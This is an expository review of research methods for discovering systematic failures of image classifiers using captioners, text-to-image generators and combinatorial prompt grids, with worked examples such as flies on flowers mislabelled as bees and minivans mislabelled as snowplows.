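# Finding systematic failures of vision models with language and generated images

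## Systematic failures and the models used to search for them

An image classifier is a model that gives a picture a label from a fixed list, such as "fly", "bee" or "minivan". It can label most pictures correctly and still repeatedly fail on one kind of picture that a person could describe in a few words. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) found that ResNet-50, a standard classifier design, is far more likely to label a fly as a bee when the fly is on a flower. Presumably, flowers are common in photographs of bees, so the model treats them as evidence for that label.

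Some systematic failures cause harm. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of skin-lesion classifiers that perform noticeably worse on darker skin, which is under-represented in their training data. Researchers used to look for such failures by hand, but since about 2022 they have increasingly used other models to describe pictures, suggest conditions to test and generate the test images.

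An older way to make a classifier fail is to alter an image's pixels. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) took a correctly classified image $x$ and looked for the smallest change $r$ that would make the network $f$ return a chosen wrong label $l$. They minimised $\|r\|_2$ subject to $f(x+r)=l$, keeping every pixel within its legal range. They succeeded on every image they tried, and the altered images were hard to distinguish from the originals by eye. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a faster way to make such images in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Theoretical work on them continues, for example in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

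An adversarial example proves that a model can be fooled, and the same altered image often fools other models too. But nobody can name the condition that causes the failure. An optimiser computes the change for one particular image, and Szegedy and colleagues describe the results as low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an image would hardly ever hit. A developer who learns of one still doesn't know which photographs to collect or when to distrust the model. With a condition that can be named, such as "a fly on a flower", the developer knows both.

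### The definition

Call the model under test the target model, $f$. Let $y$ be the true class of an image and $z$ a description in words. The images that fit the description form a slice. Wiles and colleagues look for descriptions that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid z,y)}\,[f(x)\neq y] \;>\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid y)}\,[f(x)\neq y].$$

The square bracket equals 1 when the statement inside it is true and 0 when it is false, so each side is an error rate. The left side is the error rate on images of flies on flowers. The right side is the baseline failure rate, which is the error rate on images of flies generated without asking for a flower.

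A version for one particular wrong label $\bar y$ replaces $f(x)\neq y$ with $f(x)=\bar y$ on both sides. It reveals specific confusions that are harder to see when all errors are counted together. For generated flies, the flower multiplies the overall error rate by about nine, but the rate of the specific error "bee" by nearly 500.

Taken literally, the inequality is very easy to satisfy. However we sort the flies into kinds, the right-hand side is the average of the left-hand sides, weighted by how common each kind is. Unless the model errs equally often on every kind of fly, some description will therefore satisfy the inequality, so in practice everyone requires the gap to exceed some margin. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, include this margin in the usual definition of an error slice as an explicit threshold $\tau$. A systematic failure, then, is a kind of image, describable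 in words, on which the target model errs much more often than on a stated baseline.

The baseline has to be stated because papers use different ones. *Adaptive Testing of Computer Vision Models* (Gao, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) compares the error rate on a slice with the rate on all images, whatever their class. If a model errs on 30% of crayfish images and 5% of images overall, a 30% error rate on "a crayfish on a plate" is a serious bug by that standard, but unremarkable against the crayfish baseline. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) instead subtracts the error that even the best possible classifier would make on the same slice. A fly too far away to make out raises the error rate, but it would not count because no classifier could do better. Nobody can compute this quantity for real images, so Metzen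 and colleagues test only descriptions under which the class should be unmistakable, and treat the term as zero.

The source of the baseline images can matter even more than the choice of definition. The ResNet-50 that Wiles and colleagues tested failed on 0.48% of generated flies and 8% of the flies in ImageNet's test photographs. The rates were 0.11% and 16% for Persian cats, and 0.93% and 18% for crayfish. Wiles and colleagues suspect that the image generator produces unusually typical specimens. A 4% failure rate on generated flies on flowers is high compared with 0.48% but low compared with 8%, so isolating the effect of the flower requires comparing images from the same source.

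### What each model takes in and puts out

A classifier takes a grid of pixel values and returns a score for each class on its list. The class with the highest score is the prediction. A feature extractor first turns the image into a vector (a list of numbers), and a final layer turns that vector into scores. The classifier has no output for an object outside the list, and its scores come with no explanation.

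A captioner describes an image in words. Wiles and colleagues used one named Flamingo, which described an image of a misclassified fly in short sentences about the blurred background, the fly being in focus and the yellow flower underneath. Captioners sometimes leave out the detail that matters or mention things that are not in the picture. Konforti and colleagues raise the deeper objection that a captioner has no connection to the target model's inner workings, so it can describe the picture accurately and still be wrong about what caused the error. This is a good reason to treat a caption as a failure hypothesis, meaning a proposed but untested description.

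A text-to-image generator produces a picture from a written prompt. Most generators in this field are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove a little of it at each of many steps, guided by the prompt at each step. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), the work behind the widely used Stable Diffusion, reduced the computation needed by running these steps on a compressed version of the image. Starting from different noise produces a different picture, so a single prompt can supply as many test images as the budget allows.

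Generated images do not always match the prompt. According to *FailureAtlas* (2025), an early version of Stable Diffusion gave a clock and its background the right colours only 57% of the time. Off-class images, which do not show the named object at all, are a worse problem for testing. Wiles and colleagues put the rate of wrong objects at 1.45% for unambiguous prompts, which is higher than all three of their baseline failure rates on generated images.

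A language model takes in text and returns text. These searches use it mostly to suggest conditions under which the target model might fail. Gao and colleagues asked GPT-3 what might make a stop sign hard to see, and Zhang and colleagues give "bicycle at night" as an example of a hypothesis a language model can produce from a short description of the task. Such suggestions rest on general knowledge about what makes seeing hard, so the target model may handle night-time bicycles well. Many current models accept images as well as text, which makes them both captioners and language models. These models are also tested for failures. In *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026) train one model to write questions that another answers wrongly.

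*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) introduced CLIP, which has two encoders, one for images and one for text. Both output vectors of the same length, rather than labels or sentences. Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million images with their accompanying texts. Each training step takes $N$ pairs and compares every image with every text, for $N^2$ combinations. Training raises the cosine similarity (a measure of how closely two vectors point in the same direction) of the $N$ true pairs and lowers it for the $N^2-N$ false ones. The result is a joint embedding space, in which a photograph of a fly on a flower lies near the words "a fly on a flower".

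CLIP can search a collection of photographs by embedding a phrase and fetching the images nearest to it. It can also classify images by embedding a list of class names and giving each image the label of the nearest name, which requires no training examples for those classes. In 2021, this method matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

### ImageNet and Waterbirds

Most of the target models in this field learned their classes from ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. The usual version, ImageNet-1k, dates from a 2012 competition. It has 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 validation images (50 per class), with one label on each image (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The labels for the separate test set of 100,000 images are not public, so researchers normally test on the validation images,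 as *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024) explains.

For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) had trained annotators go through the whole validation set again. About 12% of the original labels were incorrect, including those of the 3.8% of images that show no object from any of the 1,000 classes, and a third of the images should have more than one label. Some apparent model failures are therefore errors in the labels. On the corrected labels, EVA-02, a specialised classifier, reaches 91.4%, and the general-purpose GPT-5.4 reaches 77.6%.

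Waterbirds is a much smaller dataset with a failure planted in it on purpose. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, combining photographs of birds with separate photographs of backgrounds. The task is to tell waterbirds (gulls, mallards and so on) from landbirds. In training, as *Just Train Twice* (2021) sets out, 95% of waterbirds appear over water and 95% of landbirds over land, while the validation and test sets split each kind of bird evenly between the backgrounds. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) lists the group sizes:

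| Group | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 2,225 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2,225 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 642 |

Sagawa and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds in the ordinary way. Its average accuracy was 97.3% on test images with the four groups in the same proportions as in the training set, but its accuracy on the worst group was 60.0%. It had labelled every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land, so its training accuracy did not reveal the problem. Because the flaw in models trained on Waterbirds is well known, the dataset can be used to test search methods, and a good method should find that the models rely on the background. Zhang and colleagues object that planted correlations like this one are far simpler than the failures of real systems, and the test is indeed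 an easy one.

### Why an ordinary test set is not enough

A test set with 50 images per class is too small to find systematic failures reliably by sorting the images by condition and comparing error rates. If a condition holds for 1% of the photographs of some class, the chance that 50 random photographs contain no example is $0.99^{50}$, or about 60%. A more common condition might supply five images. If the model gets one of them wrong, the measured error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 72%, and that one error could easily be a bad label. Metzen and colleagues generated 400 images for each of the slices they illustrate. With that many images, the interval for a measured error rate of 20% is roughly 16% to 24%.

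Pooling the classes helps a little. Volkov and colleagues marked which validation images show a toy, a drawing or some other rendition of the object, and all ten models they tested did worse on these, by 1.3 to 9.8 percentage points. This shows that renditions are hard, but the comparison rests on 410 images, fewer than one for every two classes, which is too few to tell whether toy fire engines cause more errors than toy tigers.

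Ordinary test images aren't labeled with conditions such as weather or background, so someone has to sort them. Zhang and colleagues report that annotators spent 1,500 hours matching errors to 42 descriptions in a collection of some 12,000 images. The conditions missing from the test images may also be the important ones. Metzen and colleagues point out that a slice can be very rare where the developers gathered their data but common where the model is used.

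### The search as a sequence

Searches differ a great deal in their machinery, but the work falls into the same order:

1. Propose a failure hypothesis, such as "a fly on a flower". It can come from a caption of a misclassified image, from a list that an expert wrote, or from a language model.
2. Obtain images that fit it, along with baseline images of the same class.
3. Run the target model on both sets and compare the error rates.
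4. Check the result. The images have to show flies, they should not differ from the baseline images in some other way that could cause the errors, and the gap has to survive on a fresh batch.
5. Confirm it on real photographs, if the first images were not real. Wiles and colleagues did this with 30 pictures per query from Google Image Search.

For the second step, a generator can produce any number of images of rarely photographed conditions, but some won't show the intended class, and the images tend to be typical examples. Retrieval avoids the artificial look of generated images. Gao and colleagues used CLIP to retrieve images from LAION-5B, a collection of five billion images from the web, and had people judge whether the target model's output on each was right. However, retrieval can only return what someone has photographed and posted, and the judging takes time.

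The search can also use text instead of images. If the target model works on CLIP's vectors, or if its own vectors can be translated into CLIP's space, the vector for the words "a photo of a fly on a flower" can replace the vector for a photograph. Testing another condition then only requires typing another sentence. However, CLIP's text and image vectors occupy somewhat separate regions of the space (the "modality gap"), so a classifier may respond differently to the sentence than to the photograph.

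## Generating images, captioning the errors and testing the captions

In the search that found the fly on a flower, Wiles and colleagues generated plain pictures of flies, kept the few that the target model got wrong, and had a captioner describe them. They used these descriptions as failure hypotheses, so they did not have to start with a list of conditions to test. The method needs only the target model's predictions. They first presented it as a proof of concept at a 2022 workshop and revised the paper in 2023.

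### From a plain prompt to a short caption

The first prompt names only the class, as in "a realistic photograph of a fly (insect)." The word in brackets helps rule out other meanings of the class name. It comes from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges nouns in a hierarchy. Google's generator Imagen produces images from this prompt, and the target model labels them. The share it gets wrong is the baseline failure rate.

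An image counts as a failure only if none of the classifier's three highest-scoring labels is the true label or shares the true label's parent in WordNet. Calling a crayfish a spiny lobster is therefore not a failure, but calling a fly a bee can be, because WordNet puts flies and bees under different orders of insects. ImageNet has many similar classes, and ignoring near misses between them keeps all the failure rates low.

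In an optional next step, Wiles and colleagues sort the failures by predicted label and then group images with similar feature vectors, so that one caption can cover many images. Bad grouping may produce a caption that fits none of the images in its group, and the search may then miss a failure. But bad grouping can't add a false failure, because every caption still has to pass a test.

Flamingo, the captioner, then describes the failures. Its prompt contains three example photographs (some penguins, a celebrity and three kittens), each with a handwritten description in short sentences that cover details such as the subject, its position relative to the camera and the background. The misclassified image comes next, followed by the words "is a realistic photograph of a fly", which Flamingo continues. This ensures that the caption contains the true label. Otherwise, Flamingo might also label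 the fly a bee, and the next batch of images would show bees.

For a group of images $A$, the ideal caption is the one most likely to make the generator produce those images:

$$z_A=\arg\max_z \prod_{x\in A}\hat P(x\mid z,y).$$

There are too many possible captions to search them all, so Wiles and colleagues caption each image separately and split the captions into sentences. They pick the sentence that makes the group of images most likely, then the sentence that most increases that likelihood when added to the first, and so on up to a fixed number of sentences.

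Flamingo captioned the fly with four short sentences, two about the background, one about the focus and one about the yellow flower underneath. Imagen generates new fly images from the whole caption, and the target model labels them. If the failure rate is well above the baseline, Wiles and colleagues shorten the caption. They add each sentence to the plain prompt on its own, keep the most promising one, and try dropping its adjectives, so "It is on a yellow flower" becomes "it is on a flower". This is quick, but it could miss a failure that needs two conditions at once, such as a flower and a blurred background.

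At each step, they generated images until 20 had received a particular wrong label, then calculated the failure rates. They chose the three true classes arbitrarily and picked the wrong labels by hand: "bee" for flies, "snow leopard" for Persian cats and "chainlink fence" for crayfish. The search for a condition that explained each of these confusions was automatic.

### Large ratios and rare errors

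The target model was a ResNet-50. Each cell in the two middle columns gives the failure rate for the plain prompt, then the rate with the condition added.

| Class and chosen wrong label | Condition | Any error | Chosen wrong label | Ratio for chosen label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fly, "bee" | on a flower | 0.48% → 4.11% | 0.0014% → 0.72% | 497 |
| Persian cat, "snow leopard" | green background | 0.11% → 0.64% | 0.00022% → 0.0032% | 14 |
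| Crayfish, "chainlink fence" | in a net | 0.93% → 6.31% | 0.00047% → 1.73% | 3,721 |

Even with a ratio of 497, the model mistook a fly on a flower for a bee only about 7 times in 1,000. The ratio is so large because the baseline rate was about 1 in 70,000. No ratio can exceed 1 divided by the baseline rate, so an error that already occurs 10% of the time can become at most ten times as common, and only very rare errors can become 500 times as common.

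Persian cats are the extreme case: even against a green background, the model mistook only about 1 in 31,000 for a snow leopard, which is too rare to be much of a concern. Lynx was the most common wrong label, accounting for 87.3% of all failures on the plain prompt.

The flower also leads the model to mistake flies for things other than bees. Leaving out the "bee" errors, the failure rate still rises from 0.48% to about 3.4%, so "bee" accounts for only a fifth of the increase. That the model has learned to associate flowers with bees explains only the part of the failure that Wiles and colleagues chose to look at.

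The ratio also helps bound how often Imagen puts a fly on a flower unasked. If a share $w$ of the plain-prompt flies sit on flowers, and the model also calls these bees 0.72% of the time, they alone would produce a baseline "bee" rate of $w\times 0.72\%$. The whole baseline rate is only 0.0014%, so $w$ can be at most 1 in 497. Either Imagen almost never puts a fly on a flower unless asked, or the flowers it adds unasked are less misleading. This matters because the first step relies on the condition turning up unasked, since the opening prompt, as Metzen and colleagues point out, names the class but no subgroup.

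Wiles and colleagues list 36 more pairs of true and wrong labels for the same ResNet-50, this time looking only at the model's top prediction. Some of these failures are common:

| Class and wrong label | Condition | Plain prompt | With condition | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin, "hummingbird" | flying | 0.0032% | 7.35% | 2,264 |
| Envelope, "ping-pong ball" | white with a red dot | 1.04% | 75% | 72 |
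| Jeep, "snowplow" | parked in the snow | 0.30% | 17.86% | 59 |
| Lighter, "candle" | with a flame | 5.37% | 41.67% | 8 |

The robin has the highest ratio but the lowest failure rate. The difference between the two rates is a better guide than the ratio for a developer deciding what to fix, along with how often the condition will occur in use.

Two Vision Transformers, a newer design than the ResNet-50 that treats an image as a sequence of patches, also labelled flies as bees more often when the flies were on flowers. The effect was weaker than in the ResNet-50, with ratios of 114 and 13.5, and the better of the two made the error on 0.0027% of flies on flowers. The failures also appeared with two other image generators and in photographs from Google Image Search, though in much smaller samples.

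### Nine million Persian cats

Observing 20 cases of an error that occurs at rate $p$ takes about $20/p$ images. The snow leopard baseline took 9.1 million images of Persian cats, the crayfish baseline 4.3 million images and the fly baseline 1.4 million. With the condition added, measuring the same errors took 625,000 images for snow leopard but only 1,200 for crayfish and 2,800 for fly. In total, the first table required more than 15 million generated images.

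Wiles and colleagues needed many of these images only because they chose such rare wrong labels. If they had picked "lynx" for the Persian cats, they would have needed about 21,000 images to find 20 errors.

Most of the baseline images also made the estimate more precise than it needed to be. With 20 errors on each side, the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of 497 runs from roughly 270 to 930. If the search had stopped after 20,000 images of plain flies with no "bee" label, the baseline rate would be below 0.015% with 95% confidence, and the rate on flowers would still be about 50 times that limit. A separate significance test used a similar rule, stopping the search at 20,000 images if the wrong label never appeared. Over ten runs, the average "bee" rate was 0.58% with the flower and rounded to zero without it ($p=0.00015$).

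Wiles and colleagues say that finding a single failure case takes hundreds to thousands of calls to the generator and the classifier. They suggest that limiting how often outsiders can query a classifier would give it some protection against malicious use of the method. *Efficient Exploration of Image Classifier Failures with Bayesian Optimization and Text-to-Image Models* also treats generation as the bottleneck and uses the results so far to choose which conditions to generate next.

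### Collecting failures in bulk

The search takes less computation if it starts from images already known to be hard. ImageNet-A is a set of 7,500 real photographs collected because classifiers tend to get them wrong. Wiles and colleagues captioned each photograph in at most two sentences, generated up to 1,000 images per caption, and kept those that the target model misclassified, up to a limit for each caption. This gave 12,332 failures of a ResNet-50 and 9,536 of a Vision Transformer, both trained only on ImageNet.

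They then showed these images to other networks, counting a failure whenever the true label was missing from the top three. A second ResNet-50 that differed only in its random starting point also failed on 78% of the first one's failures. A second Vision Transformer failed on 77% of the first one's. So about a fifth of each collection reflects chance differences between training runs rather than the design or the training data. Networks first trained on the much larger ImageNet-21K did better, but they still failed on 39–53% of the ResNet-50's images and 50–61% of the Vision Transformer's.

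These rates are probably a little too high as a measure of shared weaknesses. Every network will "fail" on a generated image that doesn't show the intended class, and keeping only misclassified images makes such images a larger share of the collection.

To find out why the Vision Transformer failed, Wiles and colleagues looked up the ImageNet training images whose feature vectors were closest to those of a few failures. For a picture of a mushroom that the model had misclassified as a snail, the ten nearest neighbours all showed snails and shared features with the picture, such as a human hand. The nearest pictures of mushrooms had no hands in them. For a picture of a flagpole against snow and blue sky, the ten nearest neighbours all showed skis. These neighbours are better evidence about the cause than a caption alone, since they connect the error to particular training images.

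Training on the failures largely removes them. When 5% of each training batch came from the generated collection, the Vision Transformer's accuracy on held-out images from that collection rose from 5.6% to 88.1%, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 82.6% to 82.1%. However, if images generated from the same caption were in both the training and held-out sets, the held-out images were an easy test.

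The generated images are also not very close to real ones. The Fréchet Inception Distance is a standard measure of the distance between two image collections, where lower means closer. Measured against ImageNet's test photographs, the two generated sets scored 48.3 and 53.9, while ImageNet's own training photographs scored 2.3. ImageNet-A, a set of real but unusual photographs, scored 56.6, slightly farther than the generated images.

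### What a caption leaves out

In one example from Wiles and colleagues, the target model labelled a generated image of a crayfish as a chainlink fence. According to Flamingo's caption, the crayfish is orange, faces the camera and has two antennae, none of which explains the label. Wiles and colleagues write that the reason is obvious to anyone who sees the picture, but hard to put in a short caption.

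A generator given this caption will produce ordinary orange crayfish. The target model will presumably do about as well on them as on any other crayfish, so the search will discard the hypothesis even though the original failure was real. The retest protects against captions that give the wrong cause for a failure, but it can't recover a detail that the captioner left out.

For some failures, no captioner would help. Metzen and colleagues call this the "language bottleneck" and give the example of images that share a geometric layout, which may be difficult to describe in a prompt.

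Captioners have improved since Flamingo, but they still miss a lot. *RICO* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) tries to recover the missing details. It generates an image from the caption, shows GPT-4o both the original image and the generated one, and asks it to revise the caption where the two differ. After two rounds, captions from the model Qwen2-VL rose from 42% to 59% on CapsBench, a benchmark that checks captions with questions about the image, and from 32% to 60% on its questions about relative position. Human editors also miss details. On a subset of the images, the captions they corrected scored 51%, compared with 54% after one round of RICO.

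This would be a natural addition to the search. A copy of the crayfish would presumably lack whatever made the original look like a fence, and comparing the two might reveal it. *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) uses the same idea to score captions by how similar their regenerated images are to the original. But overall similarity is not quite the right target here, because a copy can closely match the original in colour and pose and still lack the small detail that fooled the classifier.

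Detail can also be lost before the caption is written and when an image is generated from it. *Lost in Embeddings* (2025) tested three vision-language models, and two of them wrote worse captions for images that were harder to reconstruct from the model's internal vectors. *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models* (2026) generated images from three models' captions and trained a classifier to tell which model had written the caption for each image. The best accuracy was 49.85%, compared with 33.3% for guessing, so the images lose much of what distinguishes the captions.

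Pooling many captions helps if the captioner only occasionally omits a detail. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023) pools captions of real photographs, extracting keywords from those of misclassified images and checking the keywords with a second model. This won't help if the captioner makes the same mistake whenever it sees a certain feature. *Symbal* (2026) describes a tool for finding such recurring errors, which turned up in the captions of all four multimodal models examined. The tool identified them correctly in 63.8% of its benchmark's 420 datasets, so it would still miss many.

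Zarei, Jutras and colleagues (2025), in *AUTHENTICATION*, skipped the retest and asked a strong model to explain the failures of an object detector, a model that locates objects in a picture. They generated new surroundings for a photographed car, steering the images towards ones the detector would get wrong. They then gave GPT-4o a heat map of the regions the detector had relied on and asked what might have misled it, without revealing whether it had made an error. GPT-4o described the picture and heat map accurately for 99% of 123 car images. But when the detector had made no error, GPT-4o refrained from suggesting one only 17% of the time. Telling GPT-4o the detector's results might reduce these false alarms, as Zarei and colleagues suggest, but its explanations would still need testing.

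### The loop with newer models

*Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) updates the clustering and captioning steps and applies them to real test photographs. It subtracts each class's average vector from the vectors of that class's images to remove most of what represents the object itself, so that the images group by their surroundings. A vision-language model then uses five words, ranked by importance, to describe a collage of images from each cluster. A collage should make it easier to identify what the images share than captioning them one at a time, but five words leave little room for a problem as hard to describe as the crayfish's.

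Other recent work still generates images. In *Learning from Reasoning Failures via Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), a stronger model reads a weaker model's errors and writes ten new image prompts for each. Each prompt produces ten images, and the resulting 100 images per error are used to retrain the weaker model rather than to test a hypothesis about it. The agent in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) can generate and edit images to measure how a classifier's scores change.

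AuditDM is the recent system most similar to the whole loop. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2025) used it in *Differences That Matter* to test PaliGemma2, a model that answers questions about images. A small vision-language model, Gemma3-4B, writes a detailed caption of an image, changing some details, and the image generator FLUX.1-dev turns the caption into a new image. Gemma3-4B can also write a new question about the image or instructions for editing it.

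AuditDM's main change is to train a model to find errors rather than rely on chance. Liu and colleagues trained Gemma3-4B by reinforcement learning, rewarding it whenever PaliGemma2's answer differed in meaning from the reference models' answer. The share of 20,000 attempts that exposed an error in the 3-billion-parameter PaliGemma2 rose from 21.4% before this training to 91.1% afterwards. This is far more efficient than the method of Wiles and colleagues, which needed hundreds or thousands of calls per failure, although AuditDM's task is easier because it can change the question as well as the image.

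It also has no class label for the right answer, so during training it treats the reference models' consensus as correct. Liu and colleagues checked 1,000 disagreements by hand and found that 81.3% were real failures. In another 11.5%, the question was ambiguous and both answers were acceptable. In the remaining 7.2%, nobody could have answered the question from the image.

The 91.1% figure counts individual errors. Gemma3 then sorts them into categories, such as reading clocks or counting, and Liu and colleagues compare how often a small and a large PaliGemma2 fail in each. They don't compare a described condition with a baseline, as Wiles and colleagues did for the flower, so a category like "reading clocks" is still a hypothesis about what makes an image hard. The method also takes a lot of compute. To improve one 4-billion-parameter model, they trained the auditor for 29 hours and generated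 images for 63 hours, both on 16 H100 GPUs.

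## Testing a specified list of conditions

An open-ended search can find a condition only if the generator happens to add it to a plain picture. An orange minivan seen from behind in a snowy forest would rarely appear this way. Metzen and colleagues instead list the conditions first and prompt the generator for combinations of them, a method they call PromptAttack.

### From a grid of conditions to a score

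Someone who knows the task lists the dimensions along which the images can vary and the values that each dimension can take. For minivans, Metzen and colleagues chose five dimensions:

| Dimension | Number of values | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Viewpoint | 4 | center, side, front, rear |
| Size | 4 | unspecified, small, large, huge |
| Colour | 13 | unspecified, or one of 12 colours |
| Weather | 6 | unspecified, rainy, snowy, lightning, foggy, sunny |
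| Background | 15 | unspecified, or one of 14 others such as forest, street or people |

A template combines one value from each row into a prompt, such as "rear view of small orange minivan in front of snowy forest". This gives 4 × 4 × 13 × 6 × 15 = 18,720 possible prompts. The word "minivan" gets 1.5 times its usual weight in the generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, so that the pictures more reliably show a minivan.

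Each prompt describes a slice. The risk of a slice $z$ is the target model's expected loss on images of the true class $y$ that fit the description. PromptAttack uses one minus the probability that the model gives the true class as the loss:

$$R_f(z)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim p(x\mid y,z)}\,[\,1-f(y\mid x)\,].$$

To look for errors that produce one particular wrong label $\bar y$, they use $f(\bar y\mid x)$ as the loss instead. They can reuse the same images for every wrong label, so they only need to run the generator once.

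Metzen and colleagues generate 16 images for each prompt and take the median loss rather than the mean. Suppose the model recognises every minivan with near certainty, but 7 of the 16 pictures generated for a minivan prompt show something else. The loss is close to 1 on those seven and close to 0 on the other nine, so the mean is about 0.44, which looks like a serious failure. The median is the average of the eighth and ninth smallest losses. Both come from pictures of minivans, so it stays near 0. If eight or more pictures were wrong, the median would also be high.

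The median also hides some real failures. If the model is completely wrong about four of the 16 minivans and sure of the other 12, the median is again near 0. The flies on flowers, on which a ResNet-50 failed about 4% of the time, might not affect the median at all. PromptAttack is therefore best at finding conditions that lower the model's confidence on a typical picture.

### Covering the grid with a short list

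Generating sixteen images for each of 18,720 prompts would produce almost 300,000 images. To avoid this, Metzen and colleagues use combinatorial testing, a method from software engineering. The tester chooses a number $t$, called the strength, and builds a list of prompts that includes every combination of values for any $t$ dimensions at least once.

Take a toy grid with three dimensions and two values for each. It has eight combinations, but four prompts are enough for strength two:

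| Prompt | Viewpoint | Colour | Background |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | front | white | street |
| 2 | front | orange | forest |
| 3 | rear | white | forest |
| 4 | rear | orange | street |

Every pair of values appears. The rear view, for example, occurs with both colours and both backgrounds. But no prompt describes an orange minivan from behind in a forest, so the test would miss a failure that occurs only when all three conditions are present. Testing at strength three would catch it, but on this grid that requires all eight combinations.

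For the real grid, Metzen and colleagues used strength three, which took 1,230 prompts (6.6% of the grid) and 19,680 images. The list could hardly be shorter, because the colours, kinds of weather and backgrounds alone make 13 × 6 × 15 = 1,170 trios, and each prompt contains only one of them. Nearly every such trio therefore appears exactly once, with a single viewpoint and a single size. If a failure also depends on the viewpoint, the list includes the failing combination only by chance.

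*Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2018) gives the same warning about faults that depend on more than $t$ conditions, and notes that testers usually add other tests, such as random ones. It also cites studies of ordinary software in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of failures. That figure may not hold for classifiers. A software fault typically appears whenever the triggering values occur together, but a classifier's confidence changes gradually, so an easy viewpoint could hide the effect of a difficult combination of three other conditions.

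*Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) defines combinatorial coverage as the share of valid $t$-way combinations that appear in a set of images. By this measure, the minivan list has 100% coverage for $t = 3$, even though it leaves out more than 93% of the full combinations.

A short list can also reveal a failure without identifying its cause. If the model in the toy example fails on every orange minivan seen from behind, whatever the background, only prompt 4 fails. Because one of the two street prompts fails and neither forest prompt does, the street seems as likely a cause as the colour or the viewpoint.

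This problem also affects a closely related method in *Synthetic Designed Experiments for Diagnosing Vision Model Failures* (Sarkar, 2026). It uses fractional factorial designs, which are short lists of conditions from the statistics of experiments, to estimate how strongly the model's loss depends on each dimension. Sarkar suggests that eight images can separate the effects of five two-valued dimensions, which is true only if the dimensions don't interact. If they do, the effect of a single dimension gets mixed up with the effects of pairs, as in the toy example, and the standard designs need 16 images to prevent this. Sarkar does recommend larger designs where interactions are common. The method found the flaws that Sarkar had planted in models trained on simple computer-drawn shapes and scenes, but it hasn't been tested on images from diffusion models.

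### The minivan and the snowplow

Metzen and colleagues ran their list on five ImageNet classifiers and looked for prompts that made each one mistake minivans for other vehicles. These were the strongest prompts for "snowplow", with the median probability that the model gave to that label:

| Target model | Strongest prompt for "snowplow" | Median probability |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.317 |
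| ViT-L/32 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.285 |
| ViT-B/16 | rear view, small, orange, snowy forest | 0.275 |
| ResNet-50 | center view, large, black, snowy street | 0.187 |
| ConvNeXt-B | front view, huge, purple, snowy field | 0.129 |

All five prompts include snow, and three models share the same prompt. In a larger sample of 400 images from that prompt, VGG16 labelled 25% as snowplows and ConvNeXt-B only 1%. Since ConvNeXt-B recognized minivans in the same images, the generator probably did not cause VGG16's errors. The models also mislabelled minivans as snowplows in some real photographs.

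To see which condition was responsible, Metzen and colleagues started from a plain rear view of a minivan and changed one thing at a time. The ViT-B/16 consistently recognised the minivan after each change. When they combined all the changes to show a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest, the model labelled 300 of 1,000 images as snowplows. They suggest that snowplows are orange and appear in front of snowy forests more often than minivans do, and that a rear view hides the plow, which would distinguish the two vehicles.

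Every prompt in this comparison, including the plain one, specified the rear view. The experiment shows that none of the other four changes was enough by itself, but not whether the rear view mattered or whether three of the changes would have worked as well as four. A separate analysis gives a partial answer using functional ANOVA, which divides the variation in a model's output among single dimensions, pairs, trios and so on. For "snowplow", explaining most of the variation took at least three dimensions. For "police van", background and colour together explained much of it.

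In the minivan grid, testing one change to the neutral prompt at a time takes only 37 prompts, compared with 1,230 at strength three. But a developer who tested this ViT-B/16 that way, starting from the rear view, would have concluded that size, colour, weather and background were harmless.

Small effects that add up could produce this behavior. For example, the score for "minivan" might start 6 points ahead of the score for "snowplow", and the small size, the orange paint, the snow and the forest might each reduce the lead by 2. Any one change would leave "minivan" 4 points ahead, but all four together would put it 2 points behind and change the label. Each single change would affect the scores without affecting the error rate, so a test of single changes would be more useful if it recorded the scores as well as the labels.

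Combined conditions cause problems beyond this one example. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested more than 100,000 models on data that differed from the training data in one or more ways. For example, an image might have both a background that no longer matches the class as it did in training and an object colour that the model has never seen. Several differences usually hurt performance more than one did, but when a hard difference occurred with easier ones, the easier ones tended to add little harm. Assuming that every failure requires a long combination of conditions would therefore waste effort.

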